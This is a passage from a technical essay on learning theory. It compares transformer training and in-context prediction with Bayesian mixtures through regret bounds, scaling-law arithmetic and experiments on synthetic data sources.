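which is by definition the mutual information between the weights and the data. The learner's total excess loss thus equals the number of bits that the data reveal about the network. This is an equality, and the mixture is optimal on such data, so it is also a minimum for every other learner, including a transformer trained by gradient descent.

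Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, turns this into a bound. Suppose a rough description of the network takes B bits, and a forecaster who knows only this description loses at most ε bits more per token than one who knows the exact weights. Then the data can reveal at most B bits about the rough description. Everything else they reveal about the weights amounts to at most ε bits per token, so

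expected regret ≤ B + nε.

This has the same form as the volume bound, with B in place of log₂(1/V). The argument does not need independent observations or a process that forgets its past, so it covers sequences that the single-trajectory theorem does not.

The bound applies to the optimal learner, which averages over all settings of the weights however long that takes, so it does not cover gradient descent. Jeon and Van Roy deliberately set computation aside, following Claude Shannon's approach of finding what is possible before looking for practical methods. They cite experiments in which stochastic gradient methods seemed to achieve the same trade-offs between data and error, but these are not a proof.

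The parity of 1,000 bits shows that gradient descent can fail on a function that some transformer computes. But random weights may almost never produce that function, so the example does not settle whether gradient descent is close to optimal on the functions that random transformers typically compute. Even if it is, that result would apply to language only if random transformers often produced something like human text, or if the learner did well despite having the wrong prior.

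### The missing step

A theorem about regret relative to a natural prior has to compare gradient descent with a Bayesian mixture.

| Result | Learner | Compared with | Type of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gradient descent | Zero training loss | Steps |
| Arda and colleagues | Gradient descent near its starting point | Zero training loss | Steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gradient descent with unlimited data | True function | Steps |
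| Havrilla and Liao | Best-fitting weights | True function | Examples |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | Best-fitting weights | True function | Examples |
| Lintilhac and Shaikh | A solution with small weights and low sharpness | True function | Examples |
| Limmer and colleagues | Any transformer of a given size | Its own training loss | Examples |
| Jeon and Van Roy | Bayesian mixture | True network | Regret of the mixture |
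| Lavie and colleagues | Noisy gradient descent with infinitely many heads | Bayesian posterior | Convergence to Bayes |

Theorems about how many training steps a learner needs can sometimes be combined with theorems about how many examples it needs. Arda and colleagues cite work by Deora and others (2024) that bounds both the training error and the test error of gradient descent for a single attention layer and yes-or-no labels. A low test error limits how much worse the learner does than the true function, but the Bayesian mixture may need far fewer examples to reach the same error.

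Only the last row of the table compares training with Bayesian learning. In the limit described there, the average of many long training runs has no regret relative to the Gaussian-process prior. The same is true of wide shallow networks when only the last layer is trained, on squared loss. But this prior has a fixed kernel, and it makes functions that depend on word order hard to learn.

No one has proved, for any natural prior, an upper bound on R(n) that grows more slowly than n for a transformer that learns features. The bound would have to hold for a transformer with several softmax layers, trained from ordinary random weights by gradient descent on the log loss of finitely many tokens.

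## Loss curves of language models read as regret

No theorem bounds the regret of a realistic transformer during training, but every large training run records something close to it. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text and usually goes through most of its data only once. Its loss curve therefore measures how well it predicts text it has not yet learned from, and the sum of these losses is its total log loss over training.

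### The prequential code

The summed loss is also the length of the prequential code for the data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the code to work by Rissanen in 1978 and Dawid in 1984. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol between a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob.

1. Alice and Bob start with the same training program, including the architecture, the random starting weights and the learning rates.
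2. Alice encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's probabilities, at a cost equal to the network's log loss.
3. Bob decodes the batch. Both then train on it in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical.
4. They repeat this with each new batch.

Alice never sends the weights, but Bob ends up with the trained network as well as the data. He also needs the training program, but a ten-megabyte program adds less than 0.0001 bits per token over a trillion tokens. This interpretation holds only for the first pass through the data, because on a second pass the network has already trained on the text it is predicting.

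### Summing the scaling law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their final losses. For a network so large that its size no longer matters, the loss per token after training on D tokens is

L(D) = E + B/D^b,

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Adding up the excess B/D^b over all tokens from the first to the Dth gives

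regret ≈ B · D^(1−b) / (1 − b).

The 2022 constants were E = 1.69, B = 411 and b = 0.28. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a figure in the 2022 paper, found that the published constants fitted them poorly, and refitted them to get E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. Both fits are old, but they give the order of magnitude for a trillion tokens.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
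|---|---|---|
| Excess loss at the trillionth token (nats) | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| Average excess loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Total regret (nats) | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Total regret (gigabytes) | 45 | 24 |

With the corrected constants, the code for the whole data set takes about 352 gigabytes. A predictor with a loss of only E on every token would need 328, and the other 24 gigabytes are regret.

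### What the 24 gigabytes pay for

If the training process were a Bayesian mixture that gave this comparison predictor a prior weight w, its regret would be at most log(1/w), so log(1/w) would have to be at least 24 gigabytes. In this sense, the total is a lower bound on the information needed to specify the best predictor under whatever prior the training embodies.

The trained network takes fewer bits to specify than the best predictor, because it does not yet predict as well. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the network's description length as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. For the scaling law, this is b times the total regret, or about 9 gigabytes. The remaining 15 gigabytes of regret come from the final network's excess loss of 0.085 nats per token.

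Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one code length from another, and neither code need be the shortest possible, so the difference doesn't bound anything. They also use a stricter method, requential coding, in which a student network trains on text sampled from a teacher network. This code needs bits only for the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's. In their experiments, it was typically several times shorter than the estimate from the loss curve.

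Yang and colleagues prove a firmer connection for networks that label inputs. They measure regret against the final network's loss on its own training labels. The expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives shorter descriptions to weights that the training algorithm produces more often. The theorem requires a network that nearly fits its training labels without memorizing them. A language model whose loss is still almost two nats per token may not meet this condition. The experiments used image classifiers, and three networks that fitted CIFAR-100 very badly had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length.

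The total regret is also an upper bound on R(n), the regret relative to the Bayesian mixture for a natural prior. This relies on the assumption that no predictor can average a loss below E on this data, which is the weak point of the argument. If it holds, the mixture can't do so either, whatever its prior, and R(n) is at most 1.3 × 10¹¹ nats after a trillion tokens, or 0.13 nats per token. The per-token bound falls like n^(−0.37).

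### How far to trust the limit

E comes from extending a fitted curve to infinite data. The two fits use data from the same experiments, but their values of E differ by 0.13 nats per token. Summed over a trillion tokens, that difference is as large as the entire regret under the corrected fit.

Even a perfect fit would show only where this kind of training levels off, and a better predictor might exist. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at each step according to a fixed rule about neighboring cells. The transformers saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. For rule 30, the loss curve stayed flat, so the regret measured against its own limit was close to zero. But a circuit of about 15,000 gates computes the answer exactly, and describing it takes less than half a million bits under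 the circuit prior. The transformer's regret relative to that prior therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples. If text contains patterns that are equally hard for gradient descent to find, E includes the avoidable loss from missing them.

In the corrected fit, the limited size of a network with 70 billion weights also adds 0.08 nats per token to its loss, however much data it sees. Its regret against a predictor with a loss of only E therefore grows linearly with the data. The power law describes its regret against the loss that networks of its size approach as the data grows.

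The points on the curve also come from separate training runs, each with a learning-rate schedule suited to its length. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high and the loss is usually above that of a shorter run that has finished. One long run therefore has a somewhat longer prequential code than the formula gives. To reach the formula's total, Alice and Bob would have to retrain from scratch at every point on the curve. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes that the exact code would need a new run for every sample, and instead retrains after blocks of exponentially increasing size. Retraining takes more computing time, but tuning each run adds very little to the code, since choosing among 1,000 recipes at each of 40 stages takes only 400 bits.

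### Which priors give power laws

For a model of fixed complexity, the regret of exact Bayesian learning grows like λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient. A λ of about 4.9 billion, which is not absurd for a large network, would give the same total regret as the scaling law after a trillion tokens, 1.3 × 10¹¹ nats. But the excess loss on the next token would be 0.005 nats instead of 0.085, and doubling the data would add 2.5% to the total regret instead of 55%. The scaling law is consistent with a predictor that keeps getting more complex as the data grow.

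A heavy-tailed collection of facts has this property. Suppose that text draws on an endless list of unrelated facts, and that the fact at rank r appears with frequency proportional to r^(−1.58). Under the prior, each fact has 1,024 equally likely values. A Bayesian mixture loses ten bits the first time a fact appears and nothing afterwards, so its regret is ten bits times the number of different facts seen so far. After n tokens, that number grows like n^(1/1.58), or n^0.63. The excess loss per token therefore falls like n^(−0.37), as in the corrected fit. A regret of 24 gigabytes would correspond to about 19 billion facts.

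The general rule is the balance between tolerance and prior weight that gave the coin its ½ log n. Suppose that describing a predictor to within ε nats per token takes about ε^(−s) nats. The regret is then of order

nε + ε^(−s),

and the best choice of ε makes it grow like n^(s/(1+s)). The corrected exponent corresponds to an s of about 1.7, which means that halving the tolerance makes the description 3.3 times as long.

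Jeon and Van Roy use a bound of this form to study data from a random network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Their learner is Bayesian, but its prior covers only networks of finite width. They find that the number of weights should grow in proportion to the amount of data, up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended based on experiments. Finzi and colleagues mention two other derivations. Hutter (2021) showed that certain assumptions about the data lead to power-law learning curves, and Dziugaite and Roy (2025) connect scaling laws to the complexity of the smallest model that predicts nearly optimally.

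These derivations explain how a power law could arise, but the exponent isn't enough to identify the prior. The regret bound for the Gaussian-process kernel κ grows at nearly the same rate, n^0.63, when the inputs have six dimensions, even though that prior contains no list of facts.

The exponent also doesn't show whether training is close to Bayesian. If a learner had to see each fact 100 times before remembering it, and lost ten bits each time until then, its regret would grow like n^0.63, just as the Bayesian mixture's does, but would be about six times as large. If transformers learned like this, five sixths of the 24 gigabytes would be R(n), the part that a Bayesian learner with the right prior would avoid.

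*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups scaling laws with empirical regularities such as Kepler's laws, and lists predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

### The loss records of 2026

Companies rarely publish pretraining losses for their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, the networks that pretraining produces. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token in nats (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and proposes its loss as a common measure of progress.

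The record covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these models' losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

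A single scaling law doesn't predict this acceleration. On the corrected curve, going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.11 nats, and going from one trillion to ten trillion by only 0.05. Steady growth in data should therefore bring slower progress, and an acceleration requires either much faster growth or a better recipe. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) comments on the METR analysis and suggests both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations should have to beat this one.

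Some of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. Longer tokens raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole file equally well. The test set is also small. Mowshowitz doubts the acceleration is an artifact and points to the large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 after almost three years of little change.

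The record is not a regret curve, because its horizontal axis shows dates instead of tokens and each point is a different network with its own training data. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. In December, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, so these curves leave out part of how current models learn.

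The rate of convergence thus depends on the training recipe, data and compute as well as the transformer architecture. Data may matter more than the rest of the recipe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as 12 times more compute, and better models helped as much as 3.7 times more. They had to judge the models by benchmark scores, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data sets. If two recipes make a single pass through the same data, the difference between their summed losses is the regret of one against the other, and E cancels out.

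## Trained transformers as Bayesian predictors in context

The context reading, in which the learner is a trained model with fixed weights, is easier to study than the training reading. Log loss determines which Bayesian mixture to compare the model with, and researchers can compute that mixture exactly when the data is simple enough.

### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a data source produces each training sequence in two steps. It picks task i with probability wᵢ, then draws a sequence x from that task's distribution νᵢ. The model sees only x, so from its side the sequences come from

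ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

This is the Bayesian mixture whose prior is the frequency of each task in the training data. If a model gives a sequence x the probability Q(x), its expected log loss on a new sequence is

expected loss of ξ + average of log( ξ(x) / Q(x) ),

where the average is over sequences from ξ. The second term is a relative entropy, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and ξ agree on every sequence that can occur. The mixture is therefore the unique best predictor for this training objective, even though the training program contains no tasks, prior or Bayes' rule. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, credit the argument to a 2019 paper by Ortega and others.

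The second term is also the expected value of R(n), the model's regret relative to the mixture. It reaches zero only if the architecture can represent ξ, the training data are plentiful and training finds the right weights. Genewein and colleagues call the remaining regret the amortization gap, because a single pass through the network replaces a long Bayesian calculation.

Experiments with coin flips show that a transformer learns the prior as well as the updating rule. If half of the training coins have a bias of 0.2 and half a bias of 0.8, the Bayesian mixture gives heads a probability of 0.68 after one head and 0.76 after two. If the biases are uniformly distributed, the mixture is Laplace's rule, which gives 0.67 and 0.75. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on the two-bias coins and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases,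 then tested both on the two-bias coins. Over 256 flips, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact mixtures is 2.290 bits.

### What more training can remove, and what only context can

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression, in which the context lists inputs with noisy outputs and the model predicts the output for a new input. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of the posterior, and a model's expected error splits exactly into two parts:

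- the Bayes gap, which is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the posterior mean;
- the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that the mixture itself still has about the function.

The Bayes gap corresponds to R(n)/n, and only a better-trained model can reduce it. The posterior variance is the same for every model and shrinks only as the context gets longer.

They bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example in the context the same attention weight. A small network turns each example into m numbers, the model averages these over the context, and a second network combines the average with the new input. After training on N prompts of p examples each, the gap is at most of order

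m^(−2a/q) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

up to logarithms. Here q is the number of input dimensions plus one, and a, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the mixture's prediction depends on the examples. The first term comes from summarizing the context with only m numbers, and the second from estimating the networks from limited data. With the best m, these two together fall like (pN)^(−2a/(q+2a)). For five input dimensions and a = 1 the exponent is −1/4, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples in total. The third term depends only on N. Each prompt comes from a single task, so longer prompts can't make up for too few tasks.

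This theorem, like most about the number of examples, assumes that training finds the best-fitting weights. Whether it extends to ordinary softmax attention is an open question, because the attention weights then depend on the whole prompt.

Their bound on the posterior variance holds for every architecture. Suppose there are T types of task, such as linear and non-linear regression. The variance is at most the lowest error that any learner could guarantee for the true type, plus an error from not yet knowing the type. This second error falls exponentially with the number of examples in the context. Suppose a type made up 1% of the training prompts, so the odds start at 99 to 1 against it. If each example provides one nat of evidence on average, the odds are about even after five examples. The context needed to identify the type grows only with the logarithm of T, as the log(1/w) bound would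 suggest.

They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which the exact mixture predictor can be computed. They varied N at fixed prompt lengths p of 5, 10 and 15, then varied p with N fixed at 500, 1,000 or 2,000. The gap generally shrank as either N or p grew. A formula with terms in pN and N accounted for 91% of the variation, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for p alone. They take this as support for the general shape of the bound, but not for its exponents. With enough training, the transformer's error closely followed the mixture predictor's, and about three examples were often enough to identify the type of task.

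### When the data have hidden structure

The order of regression examples doesn't matter, so a model can average over them. Text has more structure, and Feder and Urbanke test whether transformers find it. In one of their sources, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol depends only on the symbol in the same position of the previous pair. Using this structure reduces the number of free parameters a learner has to estimate from 4,032, in one 64 × 64 table of probabilities, to 112, in two 8 × 8 tables.

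With a fixed code for the pairs, two-layer transformers came within 0.124 bits per token of the exact mixture at every measured point, and four-layer transformers came within 0.05 bits. In a harder version with a 16-token vocabulary, each sequence has its own random code that the model must infer from the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the regret against a predictor that knows the source was as follows.

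| Predictor | Regret (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Transformer with two layers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Transformer with eight layers and more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian mixture that allows for the pairs | 0.038 |

The small transformers did no better than a Bayesian learner with a cruder prior, and the large ones missed the optimum by about 0.002 bits per token. Feder and Urbanke changed the number of layers and the amount of training together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

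The transformers also used information from other contexts only when it helped them predict the next token. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no record of what tends to follow it. In a source where all tokens share a preference for certain successors, a transformer's loss at these positions was 0.79 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, close to the exact mixture's improvement. In a source without shared preferences, the improvement was less than 0.0005 bits. The researchers caution that matching the mixture's loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior internally, but regret depends only on the loss. The experiments were small, with sources of at most 64 symbols and networks of at most 26 million weights.

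### Rare tasks and shifted tests

A trained model can have a small expected R(n) and still predict rare tasks badly, because the expectation is over the training distribution. Suppose one training sequence in a million comes from a particular task. The exact mixture's regret against that task is at most 20 bits. A trained model could lose 1,000 bits more than the mixture on every such sequence, and its average loss would rise by only 0.001 bits.

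Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Provable test-time adaptivity and distributional robustness of in-context learning*, prove how much a change in the mix of tasks can hurt in regression. Let E be the model's excess squared error, relative to the posterior mean, on the training distribution. If the functions lie between −1 and 1, the error on the test tasks is at most

4√((χ² + 1) · E) + twice the error of the posterior mean on the test tasks,

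where χ² measures how much more common the test tasks are in the test than they were in training. If the test consists entirely of a type of task that made up 1% of training, χ² + 1 is at most 100. An E of one millionth then guarantees a first term of only 0.04.

This first term can be as small as we like if the transformer is large enough and is trained on enough tasks, though Ma and colleagues do not say how large or how many. The second term then sets the rate. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β, it falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)) after n examples in the context. In five dimensions, halving the error takes 4.8 times as many examples when β is 2 and 3.1 times as many when β is 4. A single transformer trained on a mixture of tasks with these two β values achieves both rates without being given β. Ma and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have a faster rate on these test tasks,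 even if it is given the test distribution. Unlike the previous theorem, theirs covers softmax attention, but both assume the best-fitting weights.

Wakayama and Suzuki show that when the inputs change, the Bayes gap changes at most in proportion to the distance between the training and test prompts.

None of these bounds helps with tasks that never occurred in training. The exact mixture also fails on such tasks, and sometimes a transformer fails in the same way. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels of the 64-token source, so that the two parts of each pair no longer evolved independently. Every predictor that assumes independence then loses information it can never recover. After 1,024 tokens, the exact mixture had a regret of 2.299 bits per token and the transformer 2.309, and a longer context would not have helped either of them much.

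### Training on random programs

If the training distribution is the prior, we can choose a natural prior by choosing the training data. We can approximately sample from the Solomonoff prior by running random programs with a time limit. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on such samples in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

1. They generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, designed so that every program is valid.
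2. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17.
3. They trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol, using 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

The networks were trained only on the programs' outputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, as the limits on time, program length and output length increase, the sampled distribution approaches a normalized version of the Solomonoff prior. A network that matched this distribution perfectly would approach that prior too.

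Most random programs print something trivial. A different distribution over programs produced 137 times as many interesting programs, and the resulting prior is provably still universal if the distribution is computable and gives every finite program some probability. Sterkenburg's critique of Occam's razor uses the same freedom to choose the distribution.

One study compared transformers with LSTMs and three other recurrent designs, each in three sizes. Larger networks generally had lower regret. The study also tested a simpler family of sources, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm computes the exact mixture for this family, and the largest transformer matched it.

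The researchers had no exact mixture for random programs, so they took the program that had produced each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and used minus the logarithm of its prior probability as an upper bound on the mixture's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, even though they had to predict without seeing the program. But this doesn't limit their regret relative to the mixture, because the mixture adds up the probabilities of all programs that print the sequence, and its loss may be far below the bound. If the bound were 60 bits and a network's loss were 50, the mixture's loss might be 49 or 20, and R(n) would be 1 or 30. Limiting the regret would require a lower bound on the mixture's loss.

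Low average regret on random programs would also be compatible with the cryptographic limit on efficient learners. If a pseudorandom function takes 1,000 bits of code, random sampling produces it with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so failing on it does not measurably change the average.

The clearest failure came when Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. The LSTMs did fairly well, but the transformers failed badly, even on the simpler sources that the exact mixture predicts without trouble. The researchers suspect the cause is the way transformers encode positions, since the later positions never occurred in training. The results on R(n) therefore hold only up to the trained length, and don't show whether the average excess loss keeps falling beyond it.

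### From text to programs

The reverse experiment gives a text-trained model sequences printed by random programs. A 2025 test gave GPT-2 models 10,000 such sequences of zeros and ones, with commas between the digits. It compared them with a transformer trained on program outputs for 52,000 steps, about a tenth of the training in the 2024 experiments. It also compared them with simple statistical models that predict each bit from the last few and were trained on 10,000 other samples.

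The program-trained transformer had the lowest total loss, but its lead over the GPT-2 models was small. All the transformers easily beat the statistical models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences.

This result fits the view that learning from text produces a broad prior over patterns. It is weak evidence for anything like Solomonoff induction, because most of the sequences were short, and random programs mostly print simple patterns. A model that had only learned to recognize and continue repetitions would also do well. The comparison transformer was undertrained, so the small difference in loss doesn't show that GPT-2 was close to the exact mixture.

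Larger models provide stronger evidence of breadth. Genewein and colleagues review an experiment with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights that was trained on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the one gigabyte of test data. Leaving it out is fair under the context reading, where the trained model is given and only its learning from context counts. Small transformers with up to 20 million weights did not show this transfer to kinds of data missing from their training.

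### Too many tasks to memorize

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found that transformers can depart from the Bayesian mixture for their own training distribution. They trained transformers on linear regression tasks whose weight vectors came from a fixed list of M vectors, drawn beforehand from a Gaussian. The Bayesian mixture therefore assigns probability only to the vectors on the list. The transformers behaved like this mixture when M was small, but when M was large they behaved as if every vector from the Gaussian were possible, which gives a higher expected loss on the training distribution than the mixture does.

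So the transformer is not the optimal predictor for its training data, and its R(n) relative to the mixture over the list is positive. This regret may be small, though. With a million vectors, the list mixture has a regret of at most 20 bits against any of them, and until the context has provided about that much evidence, it predicts nearly the same as the Gaussian mixture. One could also reply that the transformer still behaves like a Bayesian predictor, but with a simpler prior. We can state the Gaussian prior in one line, whereas a list of a million vectors with eight 16-bit numbers each takes 128 million bits.

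A Bayesian account of training itself would explain this preference. If using the list saved one bit per training sequence, it would take 128 million sequences to offset the bits needed to store it. The account also fits Carroll and colleagues' later finding that at intermediate values of M the transformer first approaches the Gaussian mixture and later the list mixture. But the explanation is after the fact, and to predict when the switch happens, we would need to know how many bits it takes to encode the list under the prior implicit in training.

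### Failed consistency tests

In 2024, Falck and colleagues reported that leading language models systematically violate a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data does not matter. If a model generates the next outcome itself and then updates on it, its prediction must stay the same on average. For example, after one head, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next flip is a head with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 3/4, or a tail with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2, so the average is still 2/3.

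Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only for a perfectly trained model, and that the violations show the gap between theory and practice. This is correct, but they could say the same about violations of any size. We need to know how many bits the violations add to the model's log loss.

Failing this test doesn't show that a model has high regret relative to a mixture over human writing. The test checks whether the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant, and such a mixture should not do so, because order matters in most text. When people make up a list of coin flips, for instance, a head may well make a tail more likely to come next. A model that has learned this would fail the test while predicting its training distribution well. The violations are therefore evidence against the idea that language models treat a list of examples as a statistician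 would.

### What the model believes

Two posteriors can give the same prediction, so a match in predictions at a few points does not show which prior a model has learned. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the prior from the model's output. ("Bayes-filtered" means trained on sequences from randomly drawn tasks, as in the experiments above.) They have the model generate many long sequences from an empty prompt, then they estimate the task behind each one. For a model trained on coin flips, they record the share of ones in each sequence, and the distribution of these shares approximates the model's prior. The same procedure with a non-empty prompt gives its posterior.

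For coins with uniformly distributed biases, both closely matched the exact answers. The method also reproduced the switch from the list of training tasks to the full distribution they were drawn from as the number of tasks grows. This held for linear regression, draws of colored balls from an urn, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

The exception was linear regression with eight training tasks. When the prompt came from a task outside the list, the recovered posterior matched neither the list mixture nor the Gaussian one. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the transformer may really depart from both, or that its generated sequences may violate the conditions that make the method valid, but they cannot tell which. The exact list mixture is a poor guide for such prompts anyway, since it gives the true task zero prior weight. Training barely constrains the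 model on these prompts, and a departure there adds almost nothing to its expected regret on the training distribution.

### Regret when predictions guide decisions

A model can have low regret in log loss and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a player uses Laplace's rule to predict coin flips and always bets on the more probable side. An opponent who knows this can make every flip land on the other side, as in Putnam's argument, so that heads and tails alternate. After 100 flips, the regret in log loss against the best fixed bias is only 3 bits, but the player has lost all 100 bets. Someone who always bet on heads would have won 50.

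Mohri and colleagues define regret for decisions as the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the player's payoff, averaged over T rounds. They prove that, for any predictor, betting on the outcome it gives the highest probability can leave a regret that does not shrink as T grows. Randomizing avoids this. If the player predicts with Laplace's rule and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(√T × expected payoff), the average regret is of order (log T)/√T against any opponent, for a fixed number of actions.

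Most predictors lack this guarantee. A model that always gives heads a probability of 1/3 will lose nearly every bet if the opponent always plays heads. Mohri and colleagues repair such models by switching them permanently to Laplace's rule once their decisions have done noticeably worse than those based on that rule. The switch rarely happens on data that the original model predicts correctly, so the original and repaired models give nearly the same distribution over sequences. If a transformer can represent the original, one with four more layers can approximate the repaired version.

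The repair can be impossible if the model's window covers only the last T/2 rounds. In some cases, every model with that window either differs substantially from the original or has regret above 1/24 per round. Adding k rounds to the window reduces the regret to order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. In a small experiment with a context of 1,024 bits, a transformer trained on repaired data had nearly vanishing regret on eight test sources and still performed well on the original source.

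A proof that transformers have small log-loss regret R(n) would guarantee good forecasts, but an agent using those forecasts against an opponent would also need a suitable way of choosing actions to keep its decision regret low.

### Is internet text a natural prior?

People write a language model's training data, so the corresponding prior is the distribution of human-written text. The earlier tests for a natural prior give mixed results.

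The first test allows the definition to mention the training data, but "the distribution of internet text" could mean two things. If it means the documents a company has collected, each with equal weight, then any new document has probability zero and the mixture's loss on it is infinite. The list of regression tasks has the same problem on a much smaller scale. If it means the process that produces human writing, we can't write it down. A more precise option is Ebtekar and colleagues' version of the Solomonoff prior, with the training data as the information the learner can look up. That prior can be defined in one sentence and gives new documents positive probability, but no program can compute it.

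The second test is harder to meet, since no one can compute the probability that a mixture over human writing gives to a new page. We can find lower bounds on a model's average excess loss relative to the mixture, but not upper bounds. The mixture has the lowest expected loss on fresh text from the training distribution, so if another model has an average loss 0.05 nats per token lower on such text, the first model's excess loss is at least 0.05 nats per token.

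Text does very well on the third test. If one document in a million contains a certain kind of task, the mixture's regret against a predictor for that task is at most about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a context of 1,000 tokens. The circuit prior's bound for a function of moderate size is tens of thousands of bits, which is useless over such a context. This advantage depends on how often a task occurs in the data, and Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to say what counts as a task in internet text. The way we divide the text into tasks changes the prior weights, and therefore every bound of the form log(1/w), but it doesn't change R(n), because ξ is the same distribution under any division.

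The argument from log loss also applies only to models trained to predict text. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, rewards other things, so the objective no longer favors the text distribution as the prior.
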